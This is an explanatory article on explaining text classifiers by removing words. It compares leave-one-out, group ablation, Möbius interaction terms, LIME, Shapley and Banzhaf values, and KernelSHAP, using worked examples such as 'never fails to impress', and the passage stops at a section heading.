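# Removing groups of words or one token at a time: explaining the decisions of language classifiers

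## What does it mean to explain a text classifier by removing words?

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of labels. Examples include spam filters and models that sort film reviews into positive and negative. Most text classifiers are now neural networks with millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can read the reason for a particular decision from them. A common way around this is to remove some words from the input, run the classifier again, and see how much the output changes. If it changes a lot, the missing words presumably mattered to the decision.

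In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trace the reasoning behind removing words to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that differ in one circumstance and attributes any difference in the result to that circumstance. They count 26 existing explanation methods that work by removal, for images and tables as well as text.

A practical advantage of removing words is that it requires only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Methods based on gradients (the sensitivity of the output to tiny changes in the input's numerical form) need the model's weights, which commercial services generally do not expose, as Delaunay points out in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026). Removal also directly measures a change in the output that gradients only approximate. The drawback, as Yin and Neubig note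 in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), is the computation needed to run the model again on every altered input.

### What goes in and what comes out

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as a running example in *SPEX*. A classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative processes this sentence as a series of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For simplicity, we treat each word as one token, so n = 6. Real tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, often split an unusual string such as the blood-pressure reading "68/40" into several. Delaunay therefore computes scores for whole words, because people think in words, as well as for the fragments that the model processes.

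The classifier outputs a probability for each label. In one of Delaunay's examples, a classifier for emergency departments takes a note about a man with sudden chest pressure and returns 0.896 for "immediate" care, 0.061 for "urgent" and 0.043 for "non-urgent". An explanation focuses on one label, normally the most probable one, and tracks how its probability p changes as words are removed. Having only a few labels makes this easier than explaining text generation, where the model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Yin and Neubig argue that grammar, tense and meaning all affect each of those choices, so a single score per input word mixes several reasons together.

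Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, so researchers often use the log-odds instead, ln(p/(1 − p)), which many papers call the logit. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, 0.9 to about 2.2 and 0.99 to about 4.6. A rise from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.04 to the log-odds, while a rise of the same size from 0.989 to 0.999 adds 2.41. This matters when a classifier is very confident, because removing a word can weaken the evidence considerably but barely change p. Kang and colleagues measure the log-odds of the positive label in their sentiment example, and Delaunay runs the same explanation method on both scales and compares the results.

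### The value function

To compare removals, let N be the full set of tokens in a text and S any subset of it. The value function v(S) is the classifier's output for the explained label, as a probability or as log-odds, when only the tokens in S remain. So v(N) is the output on the complete text, and v(∅) is the output when every token has been removed. A text of six tokens has 2⁶ = 64 subsets, each with a value of v. A 100-token review has more than 10³⁰, which is too many to compute, so explanations of all but the shortest texts rely on a tiny sample of these values.

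*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) calls this general idea "subset functions" and shows that explanation methods that look quite different can share the same subset function. Conventions vary. In *SPEX*, S stands for the removed tokens rather than the remaining ones, which reverses every formula. Defining v also requires choosing how to remove tokens, whether by deleting them, replacing them with a mask symbol or substituting other words.

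### One token at a time

The simplest use of v is leave-one-out, or single-token erasure. It scores token i by the change in output when that token alone disappears:

score(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

This takes one run on the full text and one for each token, n + 1 in all, or seven for the example. Each run is called a query, and the computation an explanation needs is usually measured in queries.

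Suppose the classifier gives the full sentence a 0.98 probability of being positive, and gives "Her acting fails to impress" only 0.20 (both numbers are invented). Then "never" scores 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78 in probability, or 3.89 − (−1.39) = 5.28 in log-odds. Kang and colleagues describe the same reversal, with the score going from positive to negative when a mask replaces "never".

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, established erasure as a general method for explaining neural networks in language processing. Using three networks trained on sentences from film reviews, they erased each word and scored it by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They also looked for the smallest set of words that flips the label when removed together, so this literature has included removing groups of words from the start.

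Scores can be negative, and negative scores can help reveal a classifier's errors. When Li and colleagues erased "bonehead" from a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", the correct, strongly positive label became more probable. The network had apparently treated the word as negative, although the review used it affectionately. Li and colleagues base their scores on the correct label, so finding errors this way requires labelled data. Delaunay's scores are based on the predicted label and can explain a decision even when nobody knows whether it was right.

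*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) calls the same subtraction "feature ablation", replaces the token with a padding symbol, and credits the idea to 2014 work by Zeiler and Fergus on image networks. The unit removed doesn't have to be a word. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) applies leave-one-out to passages of a language model's input, and examines how few calls to the model are enough to approximate all the scores at once.

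### Several tokens together

Group ablation keeps the formula and puts a set of tokens, G, in place of the single token:

effect(G) = v(N) − v(N without G)

If G contains one token, this is the same as leave-one-out. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, define "input ablation" in this general form. In their example, they delete a hint ("Hint: B") from a question about the first US president and check whether the model's answer changes. They allow any measure of the difference between two outputs, and for a classifier we can subtract one output from the other.

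Group ablation is context-preserving in the sense that the rest of the text stays where it was. The example shows why the choice of group matters. Erasing "never" alone leaves "fails" behind, which turns praise into a complaint that the reviewer never made. Erasing "never fails to" as a unit leaves "Her acting impress", which is ungrammatical but contains no word that points the other way. If the classifier gives this remnant a probability of 0.95 (again an invented number), the whole phrase has an effect of 0.03 in probability or 0.95 in log-odds, far less than the log-odds effect of 5.28 for "never" alone. Both measurements are correct, but only the smaller one shows what the whole phrase contributes to the verdict, because the larger one comes from leaving "fails" without its negation.

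"Context-preserving" has no settled meaning. Some authors use it for replacement text that reads naturally, such as text generated by the methods examined in *Double Trouble* (2021), which use a language model trained to fill in blanks.

Removing larger groups of words makes it harder to tell which word mattered. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) compares sentences and tokens as units for explaining models that write summaries. Selecting or removing whole sentences guarantees grammatical input, while selecting tokens locates the relevant word more precisely but produces text that is not fully natural. *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features* (2021) removes both sets of words and whole sentences. It uses removal rather than substitution because a substitute, such as an antonym,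 introduces a new concept that can itself change the prediction.

### What a method removes and what it scores

So far each removal has produced its own score, but a method can also remove hundreds of different groups and still end up with one number per token. Treating "removes groups" and "scores groups" as the same property causes much confusion. In Covert and colleagues' framework, a removal method consists of three independent choices: how to remove features, which output to follow, and how to summarize the results. Leave-one-out, which scores each feature by removing it alone, is one way to summarize. Six entries in their catalogue use it, while eleven use the Shapley value, a token's average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the tokens.

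For text classifiers, three families cover most of the ground:

| Family | What it removes | What receives a score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One token at a time | Single tokens |
| Token-scoring group methods (LIME, SHAP) | Many different groups | Single tokens |
| Interaction methods (SPEX, Faith-Shap) | Many different groups | Combinations of tokens, as well as single tokens |

LIME, as *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes it, makes many copies of a text with different words deleted and records the classifier's confidence on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values from a similar collection of altered copies. Both produce an additive explanation, in which each token has one score and the predicted output for any subset of tokens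 is a baseline plus the sum of their scores. Interaction methods also score combinations, so "never" and "fails" can have a joint score separate from their individual ones.

If LIME or SHAP improves on leave-one-out, then, observing the classifier under many removals would seem to help, even if the explanation is still a list of scored words. An improvement from an interaction method over LIME or SHAP would instead mean that such a list is too limited a format. In the running example, LIME and SHAP remove "never" and "fails" together in some of their altered copies, but according to Kang and colleagues, such methods still give each word a positive score and miss the double negative.

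Some experiments isolate the effect of the explanation's format by holding other things fixed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) matches each technique for scoring single tokens with a counterpart that scores pairs of tokens, such as ordinary Shapley values with "bivariate" ones. To interpret a claim that group removal "works better", the reader needs to know which methods were compared.

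### Faithful or merely convincing

A highlighted sentence can appeal to a reader and still misdescribe the classifier. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right. For example, Delaunay recounts that much research has found that the reasons language models write for their own answers often fail to match the process that produced those answers, however sensible they sound.

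Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and the judge takes it for the model's real reasoning, the result may be the worst possible outcome. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They therefore hold that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings of explanations or human annotations of the "right" words. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one.

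The film review illustrates the same point. If removing "fails" lowers the classifier's output, a positive leave-one-out score for "fails" correctly describes the classifier, even though it seems implausible because "fails" is a negative word. Highlighting only "impress" would seem more plausible but could misrepresent how the classifier behaves.

Probably none of the three families can be fully faithful. An explanation simple enough for a person to understand is an approximation, so it loses information and will misrepresent what the model does on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks and on which inputs, instead of collecting counterexamples to show that it is not faithful everywhere. That seems right, and it means that the families should be compared by measuring how faithful they are. Jacovi and Goldberg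 also note that using highlighted words as explanations assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. They do not endorse this assumption, and it does not hold for a phrase like "never fails", in which "never" reverses the meaning of "fails".

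## What does removing one token at a time miss?

The effect of removing "never" depends on whether "fails" is still in the sentence, and leave-one-out doesn't test the sentence without both. Four runs of the classifier are enough to measure this dependence exactly, one for each combination of keeping or removing the two words, with "Her acting" and "to impress" always left in place. The log-odds of the positive label below are invented, like the numbers in the previous section, but rounder to make the sums easy to follow.

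| Text | Words kept | Log-odds (v) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her acting to impress | neither | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Her acting never to impress | never | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Her acting fails to impress | fails | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Her acting never fails to impress | both | 2.5 | 0.92 |

In game theory terms, this is a game in which the words are the players and v gives the payoff to each group of players.

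Leave-one-out uses three of the four rows. "Never" scores 2.5 − (−2.0) = 4.5, and "fails" scores 2.5 − (−1.5) = 4.0. Each score is correct for deleting that word alone, but the two can't be added to get the effect of deleting both. Removing both words lowers the log-odds by only 1.5, to 1.0, and the label stays positive. Adding the scores would give a drop of 8.5, to −6.0, which is a probability of about 0.002.

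### Möbius terms

We can separate the effect of each word from their interaction by starting with the text without either word, which has log-odds of 1.0. Adding only "never" changes the log-odds by −2.5, and adding only "fails" changes them by −3.0. If the words acted independently, adding both would give 1.0 − 2.5 − 3.0 = −4.5. The actual value is 2.5, so the interaction is 2.5 − (−4.5) = 7.0.

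The numbers −2.5, −3.0 and +7.0 are the Möbius terms of the game. The Möbius term m(T) of a set of tokens T is the part of v(T) that the terms of its smaller subsets don't account for. The general formula is

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|U|) v(U), summed over all subsets U of T,

where |T| is the number of tokens in T. For a pair this becomes v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither), or 2.5 + 1.5 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 7.0. Going the other way, v(S) is the sum of m(T) over all subsets T of S, including the empty one, whose term is just v(neither). Here that gives 1.0 − 2.5 − 3.0 + 7.0 = 2.5. The terms therefore hold exactly the same information as the outputs, arranged by which tokens act together.

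Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an AND pattern, which affects the output only when all its members are present. So the model's output includes the +7.0 only when both words are in the sentence, and masking either one removes all of it.

The +7.0 is also specific to this sentence, because the other four words stay in place throughout. In a game over all six words, it would be the sum of every term that contains both "never" and "fails", including a three-way term with "impress".

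### Why leave-one-out counts an interaction twice

Removing a token eliminates every Möbius term it belongs to and leaves the others alone. Its leave-one-out score is therefore the sum of all the terms that contain it:

v(N) − v(N without i) = Σ m(T), summed over all T that contain i.

The leave-one-out score is −2.5 + 7.0 = 4.5 for "never" and −3.0 + 7.0 = 4.0 for "fails". Both scores include the full interaction of 7.0, added to the word's own effect. You can't tell from the 4.5 alone that "never" has a negative effect by itself, since a word with an independent effect of +4.5 and no interactions would get the same score.

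Deng and colleagues prove this result for "Occlusion-1", the image version of leave-one-out, as part of a comparison of 14 attribution methods. In their example, a network recognises a study room by computing 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it isn't. With all three objects present, the output is 5. Leave-one-out gives the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2. These add up to 9 because the method counts the three-way interaction three times. They argue that a faithful method should credit an interaction only to the objects involved in it, and that the credits should add up to the size of the interaction. Leave-one-out meets only the first requirement, while the Shapley value meets both by dividing each interaction equally among its members.

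Group ablation counts each interaction once. Removing a group G eliminates every term that contains at least one member of G, so the effect of removing "never" and "fails" together is −2.5 − 3.0 + 7.0 = 1.5. This is the effect of the whole phrase and shouldn't be assigned to each word in it. Deng and colleagues show that when an image method removes a whole patch and assigns the full change to every pixel inside, some pixels receive credit for interactions they play no part in.

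The overcounting follows a simple rule. Add up the leave-one-out scores of all the tokens, and a term with two members appears twice, a term with three members three times, and so on. The total effect of removing everything, v(N) − v(∅), contains each term once. Subtracting gives

sum of leave-one-out scores − total effect = Σ (|T| − 1) m(T), summed over all nonempty T.

Single-token terms drop out of the gap, pair terms count once, and triple terms count twice. In the "never fails" game, the gap is 8.5 − 1.5 = 7.0, which is the pair's Möbius term. In the study room example, it is 9 − 5 = 4, twice the three-way interaction of 2. The gap is a warning sign that takes only one query, v(∅), beyond those for leave-one-out.

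Engineers encountered this gap long before anyone applied it to classifiers. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, describe how the Tennessee Valley Authority divided the costs of its dam systems in the 1930s. Each participant first paid its "separable cost", the total cost minus what the project would cost without that participant. In many such problems the separable costs add up to less than the total, presumably because dropping one purpose from a multipurpose dam saves little. The engineers called the remainder the "nonseparable cost" and looked for a fair way to divide it. This remainder is the gap with its sign reversed. One of their solutions was to split it equally. For "never" and "fails", the remainder is −7.0, so an equal split takes 3.5 from each score and leaves 1.0 and 0.5. With two words, these are also the Shapley values.

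### Redundancy and synergy

Two tokens are redundant when either one alone affects the classifier's output as much as both together, and synergic when neither has any effect without the other. The next table compares pure cases of each with two independent tokens, again using invented log-odds.

| Tokens A and B | v(neither) | v(A) | v(B) | v(both) | Leave-one-out scores | Effect of removing both | Pair term |
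|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 and 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Synergic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 | +3 |

Redundancy is probably more harmful than synergy for someone using leave-one-out. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either alone is enough for the classifier to label it positive. Both words score zero, as they would if the classifier didn't use them, even though the decision depends entirely on them. Synergic words at least show up in the explanation, but each gets full credit for an effect they produce jointly. The synergic pair and the independent pair have identical leave-one-out scores, so distinguishing them requires removing both words together.

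The two kinds of error can also cancel, so a gap of zero doesn't prove that the tokens act independently. If a text contains a redundant pair, A and B, and a synergic pair, C and D, and each pair adds 3 to the output, the leave-one-out scores are 0, 0, 3 and 3. They sum to 6, and removing all four tokens also lowers the output by 6, so the gap is zero. But adding the scores within each pair gives a predicted drop of 0 for removing A and B and 6 for removing C and D, while the actual drop is 3 for each pair. A nonzero gap proves that some tokens interact, but it is a weighted sum of terms with different signs, so its size may understate how much they interact.

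The sign of a pair's term can mislead too. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) discusses the words "bad" and "awful", which both lower a review's score but overlap. Say the log-odds are 0 with neither word, −3 with only one, and −4 with both. The pair term is then −4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = +2, although the phrase isn't positive. The paper criticises an existing interaction index for giving the pair a positive attribution when it should be negative. A positive term can indicate redundancy when the words' separate effects are negative, as can a negative term when they are positive. "Never" and "fails" also have negative separate effects and a positive pair term, but they aren't redundant. Their term of +7.0 is larger than the 5.5 that the two words subtract separately, so it reverses their effect, whereas the overlap between "bad" and "awful" only reduces it.

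Synergy and redundancy also have other definitions. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes them for correlated input features, so the distinction there depends on how features vary together in the data as well as on how the model uses them. Two words could be redundant in that sense because they usually appear in the same reviews. The Möbius terms here describe only how one classifier responds to altered versions of one text.

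### The same words can interact on one scale and not on another

Whether two tokens interact depends partly on the units of the output. In the independent pair from the table, each cue adds 3 to a base of 0 in log-odds, and the effects add up exactly. In probability, the text gets 0.500 with neither cue, 0.953 with one and 0.998 with both. Removing one cue lowers the probability by only 0.045, while removing both lowers it by 0.498, more than five times the sum of the two separate effects. The pair term is −0.408, so someone who looked only at probabilities would conclude that the cues were largely redundant.

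This is saturation, where the first cue has already moved the probability most of the way to 1, so the second can raise it only slightly. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds the same contrast with Shapley values. For a simple model, a feature's Shapley value depends on that feature alone when measured in log-odds, but on all the other features as well when measured in probability. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) says that additive methods are inherently limited in explaining classifiers because probabilities are not additive, and proposes explaining the log-odds instead.

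Using log-odds removes the interactions that come from squeezing the output between 0 and 1, but not those inside the classifier. Many neural networks contain units that add up their inputs and output zero unless the sum is positive, and *How does this interaction affect me?* points out that even this operation makes two inputs interact. The reversal in "never fails" would also remain under any change of scale that keeps outputs in the same order. Adding "fails" lowers the output when "never" is absent and raises it when "never" is present, which an additive model can't reproduce. In probability, the leave-one-out scores for "never" and "fails" are about 0.80 and 0.74, while removing both words lowers the probability by 0.19.

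Reducing a probability to a yes-or-no label discards more information, and it can make the effects of single removals overlap heavily. In *Stop Removing Stopwords*, Dickinson (2026) trained a classifier to label US Supreme Court opinions as liberal or conservative. He then removed each of about 18,500 words in turn from the whole collection, retrained the classifier each time, and recorded the change in F1, a measure of classification performance that runs from 0 to 1. For 78 of the words, removing that word alone raised F1 by more than the measurement error. Those gains add up to 0.1066, but removing all 78 words together raised F1 by only 0.0083 on the same data. In a second task, identifying decisions that rest on constitutional law, the individual gains for 95 words added up to 0.0568, but removing them together raised F1 by only 0.0026.

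Dickinson attributes most of the shortfall to a pool of borderline opinions. The 78 removals changed 2,890 classifications but only 330 different opinions, so the average opinion is counted almost nine times. If removing any one of nine words changes an opinion's label, each word gets full credit for one change, just as each synergic token does. Dickinson's result is analogous but doesn't test explanations, because he retrained the classifier after each removal and measured its performance on many documents. He also notes that his design can't find words that change an opinion's label only when removed together.

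### Testing every combination in short requests

With a short text, you can run the classifier on every subset of words and calculate all the Möbius terms. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, did this for two "typed decision models", classifiers that receive a text, a question and a list of options in ordinary language and return a probability for each option. One, Laya, has public weights, and Brom tested several trained versions of it. The other, Jev, is available only through an online interface that rounds probabilities to two decimals. The texts were short requests to a virtual assistant, 1,000 in Portuguese and 1,000 in English, and the models had to choose the user's intent from five options.

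If a request had at most eight words, Brom treated each word as a unit. Otherwise he divided the request into eight spans of nearly equal length. A request therefore had at most 2⁸ = 256 subsets of units. For each subset, he deleted the other units and recorded the log-odds of the option the model had chosen for the full request. Deletion produces texts unlike those the models were trained on, so as a partial check he repeated some comparisons, replacing words with unrelated ones instead of deleting them.

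Leave-one-out was informative on average. When Brom removed words from the highest leave-one-out score to the lowest, the probability of the original decision fell faster than when he removed words at random, in all four Laya configurations he tested this way. But the average conceals large differences between requests. A version of Laya that he had trained further on Portuguese requests assigned a Portuguese question about the time difference between California and New York to the "datetime_convert" intent with probability 0.997, and the single word "horária" (roughly "time", as in "time difference") accounted for 0.995 of that. The same version assigned "me notificar sobre os eventos no meu calendário" ("notify me about the events on my calendar") to "calendar_set" with a similar probability, 0.9999, but no single removal changed the decision.

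Brom interprets the calendar request as a case of redundant evidence. That's plausible, since "notify", "events" and "calendar" all suggest the same intent, but a decision can also survive because the model favours an option even without any text. This is a real possibility here, because when Brom gave the further-trained version an empty text, it chose the same option as for the full request in 41.9% of cases, against 20% by chance. A Möbius calculation assigns this preference to the term for the empty set, v(∅), rather than to any word. Leave-one-out scores are close to zero in both situations, but v(∅) distinguishes them.

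#### Are words and pairs enough?

The full set of Möbius terms for eight units has 256 entries, too many to read. Brom therefore checked how well a model with only a constant, a number for each unit and a number for each pair could reproduce all the outputs. Before looking at the results, he decided that this model should account for at least 60% of the variation among the outputs in the median request. It accounted for 86% to 93% for the two versions of Laya he used, in both languages. Scores for single words and pairs therefore adequately describe the outputs for requests this short.

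The numbers in that description have to come from fitting the model to all the outputs. Calculating the Möbius terms and discarding those with three or more members works badly. Brom found that the median share of variation this accounted for was negative, which is worse than predicting the average output every time. To see how this can happen, suppose a text has three redundant cues, and the output is 3 when any of them is present and 0 otherwise. Each single term is +3, each pair term is −3, and the triple term is +3. If you drop the triple, the predicted output for the full text is 9 − 9 = 0 when the true value is 3, and the share of variation accounted for over the eight subsets is −14%. If the single and pair terms are fitted instead, they account for 86%, because fitting can spread the error over all the subsets. So words and pairs can suffice even when higher-order Möbius terms are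 large, because a fitted pairwise model can account for most of their effect.

#### Planted words

Brom inserted five made-up tokens into Laya's Portuguese training data so that he could test whether explanations identify the kind of evidence behind a decision in cases where he knew the answer. One determined an intent by itself (unique), two were interchangeable signs of a second intent (redundant), and two indicated a third intent only when they occurred together (synergic). He trained the model three times with different random starts, and each time it learned all three rules with at least about 97% accuracy.

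A classifier can learn a rule without representing it in the expected form. Brom specified in advance what the Möbius terms should look like for each type. For the redundant pair, he required a negative pair term at least half as large as the smaller of the two single terms, and every redundant test item met this. Only 35% to 38% of the unique items and 3% to 6% of the synergic items had the expected pattern. The unique token pushed the probability so close to 1 that the computer rounded it to 1, so the token's own effect couldn't be separated from its interactions. Each synergic token was designed to have no effect alone, but it shifted the log-odds by a median of 2.4, compared with about 17 for the joint term. The model had learned only an approximate AND rule. Brom therefore tested the explanation methods only on the redundant type, and his results don't show whether the methods can recognise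 unique or synergic words.

For the redundant type, he rounded Laya's probabilities to two decimals to imitate Jev and scored each method on a scale from 0 to 1. The Shapley interaction index, which averages a pair's interaction over many choices of surrounding words, scored 0.901. HEDGE, a method that breaks a text into a hierarchy of phrases, scored 0.889. A simpler signal, a word's leave-one-out score minus the change from adding the word to an empty text, scored 0.773. This difference equals the sum of all interaction terms that contain the word. For "never" in the two-word game it is 4.5 − (−2.5) = 7.0, and for a redundant word in the earlier table it is 0 − 3 = −3. A Bayesian model that Brom had designed to handle rounding scored only 0.300.

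Even without rounding, the exact Möbius terms scored 0.632, well below the interaction index with rounding. One likely reason is that the Möbius term of a pair uses only four outputs, all from texts with every other word removed. We may learn little from a request reduced to one or two words about how those words affect the output in a complete sentence. The pair term in the "never fails" game doesn't have this problem because the other four words stay in place.

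#### What rounding does to leave-one-out

Jev's interface makes redundancy look more common than it is because it rounds probabilities to two decimals. If two independent cues are worth 6 log-odds each, from a base of 0, one cue gives a probability of 0.998 and both give 0.999994. Both values round to 1.00, so each cue gets a leave-one-out score of zero. Probabilities that round to 1.00 are the norm for Jev, which gave its chosen option at least 0.995 in 71% to 79% of the full requests, depending on the version and language. From the rounded values, Brom could establish that at least one unit mattered in 60% to 70% of decisions, but could identify the most important one in only 17% to 21%.

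He also compared how quickly removing units in each method's order made the decision collapse. For each request, he scored a method from 0 to 1 by the share of all possible removal orders that its order outperformed. Shapley values beat leave-one-out by 0.05 to 0.23 in all six of the Laya and Jev cases he compared. On Jev's rounded outputs, Shapley orders averaged 0.94 to 0.96 and leave-one-out orders 0.71 to 0.75. Most units there had a leave-one-out score of exactly zero, so the tie-breaking rule decided their order.

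## How do removals of many groups become scores?

Unlike leave-one-out, which gets each score from a single removal, a method that removes many overlapping groups needs a rule for combining its measurements into scores. If deleting "never" and "to" together lowers the log-odds by 4.0, and deleting "never" and "fails" together lowers them by 1.5, neither number alone gives the contribution of "never". The usual solution is to fit a simple equation, with one coefficient per word, that reproduces all the measured outputs as closely as possible, and to use the coefficients as scores. LIME and KernelSHAP both work this way. They differ mainly in which removals count most in the fit, which can change the scores substantially.

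### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier's decision by approximating the classifier in the neighbourhood of one input. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the standard implementation does with a text of d distinct words:

1. LIME draws a number s between 1 and d, with every number equally likely, and deletes s distinct words at random. If a chosen word occurs ten times, all ten copies go.
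2. It runs the classifier on the shortened text and records the probability of the explained label.
3. It repeats these two steps, 5,000 times by default.
4. It gives each shortened text a weight, which is lower the more words are missing.
5. It fits the equation v(S) ≈ β₀ + the sum of βᵢ over the words in S, making the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible. The coefficients βᵢ are the scores.

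Researchers call the pattern of kept and deleted words a mask, which is different from the mask symbol that some methods put in place of a removed word. The weight of a mask depends only on how many words it deletes:

weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν sets how quickly the weight falls, and its default is 0.25. In a six-word sentence, a copy with one word missing has a weight of 0.94, a copy with three missing has 0.50, and a copy with five missing has 0.06. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the length of the explanation, so LIME can first select a fixed number of words and then fit coefficients only for those.

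Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The scores for the "never fails" sentence also depend on the bandwidth. If the other four words have no effect and LIME fits log-odds using enough copies to make chance negligible, "never" scores about 2.1 and "fails" about 1.6 at the default bandwidth. At a very wide bandwidth, where all copies have nearly the same weight, they score about 0.8 and 0.3. Each of the four irrelevant words scores about −0.2 at both bandwidths, because a sum of separate word effects can't match the outputs and some of the error ends up in their coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau show that, at wide bandwidths, the scores of irrelevant words shrink as the number of distinct words grows.

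### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Game theory instead starts from the marginal contribution of a token i to a set T of the other tokens. This is v(T with i) − v(T), the change in output from adding i when only T is present. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value both average this quantity over all possible sets T, but they weight the sets differently.

The Shapley value imagines adding the tokens one at a time in a random order, and averages a token's marginal contribution over all orders. As a formula, with t for the number of tokens in T,

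Shapley value of i = Σ [t! (n − t − 1)! / n!] × [v(T with i) − v(T)], summed over all T that don't contain i.

In the "never fails" game, adding "never" first changes the log-odds by −2.5, and adding it second changes them by 4.5. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the average is 1.0. For "fails", the two changes are −3.0 and 4.0, which average 0.5.

The Banzhaf value gives every set T the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, while the Shapley value gives every size of T the same total weight, 1/n. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) sets out both formulas. Under Shapley weights, the empty set and the set of all other tokens each count far more than any particular set in between, because each is the only set of its size. Under Banzhaf weights, the middle sizes dominate because most sets contain about half of the tokens. In a 100-token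 review, the leave-one-out score has 1% of the weight in a token's Shapley value and a negligible share in its Banzhaf value. More than 95% of the Banzhaf weight falls on texts that keep between 40 and 59 of the other 99 tokens. Few readers would recognise such fragments as reviews, and a classifier may respond to them erratically.

Shapley values always add up to the total effect, v(N) − v(∅), a property called efficiency, but Banzhaf values may not. For example, three tokens may be redundant, so that the output is 6 if any of them is present and 0 otherwise. Adding a token changes the output only when both of the others are absent, which is true for one of the four possible sets T. Each Banzhaf value is therefore 6/4 = 1.5, and the three add up to 4.5 instead of 6. Each Shapley value is 2, so the three add up to 6.

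The Shapley and Banzhaf values differ in how much of each Möbius term m(T) they give to the tokens in T. The Shapley value splits the term equally, so each token gets m(T)/|T|, while the Banzhaf value gives each token m(T)/2^(|T|−1). These shares are the same when T has one or two tokens, so the Banzhaf values of "never" and "fails" are also 1.0 and 0.5.

### KernelSHAP

LIME's regression and the Shapley value look unrelated, but Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that the regression produces Shapley values under one particular choice of weights. Their method, KernelSHAP, drops LIME's penalty on complicated explanations and weights each set S of kept tokens by the Shapley kernel:

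weight(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

Here C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. The formula gives infinite weight to the full text and the empty text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes how KernelSHAP treats these two texts as hard constraints, so the baseline must equal v(∅) and the baseline plus all the scores must equal v(N). If the regression includes every possible mask, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Equal weights on every mask would give the Banzhaf values instead.

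The table below compares the share of the total weight on masks of each size in a six-word sentence. LIME's share combines how often it draws masks of each size with the weight it gives them.

| Words removed | LIME, default bandwidth | KernelSHAP | Equal weights (Banzhaf) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not drawn | fitted exactly | 2% |
| 1 | 38% | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| 3 | 20% | 15% | 31% |
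| 4 | 10% | 16% | 23% |
| 5 | 2% | 26% | 9% |
| 6 | under 1% | fitted exactly | 2% |

LIME gives the most weight to texts close to the original, whereas KernelSHAP weights texts with only one word left as heavily as texts with only one word missing. KernelSHAP's weighting is hard to defend if the aim is to describe the classifier's behaviour near the original text.

Lundberg and Lee defend the Shapley kernel by its formal properties instead. They show that Shapley values are the only additive explanation with local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the baseline and scores add up to the output on the full text. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input scores zero. Consistency means that if a classifier changes so that a token contributes at least as much as before in every context, the token's score doesn't fall. LIME chooses its weights by rule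 of thumb, so it must violate local accuracy, consistency or both. In the "never fails" example, its default explanation predicts log-odds of about 1.4 for the full sentence, but the true value is 2.5. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) also finds that the choice among reasonable sets of weights significantly affects how the effects of non-linear models are divided among features.

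### Correct totals can hide an interaction

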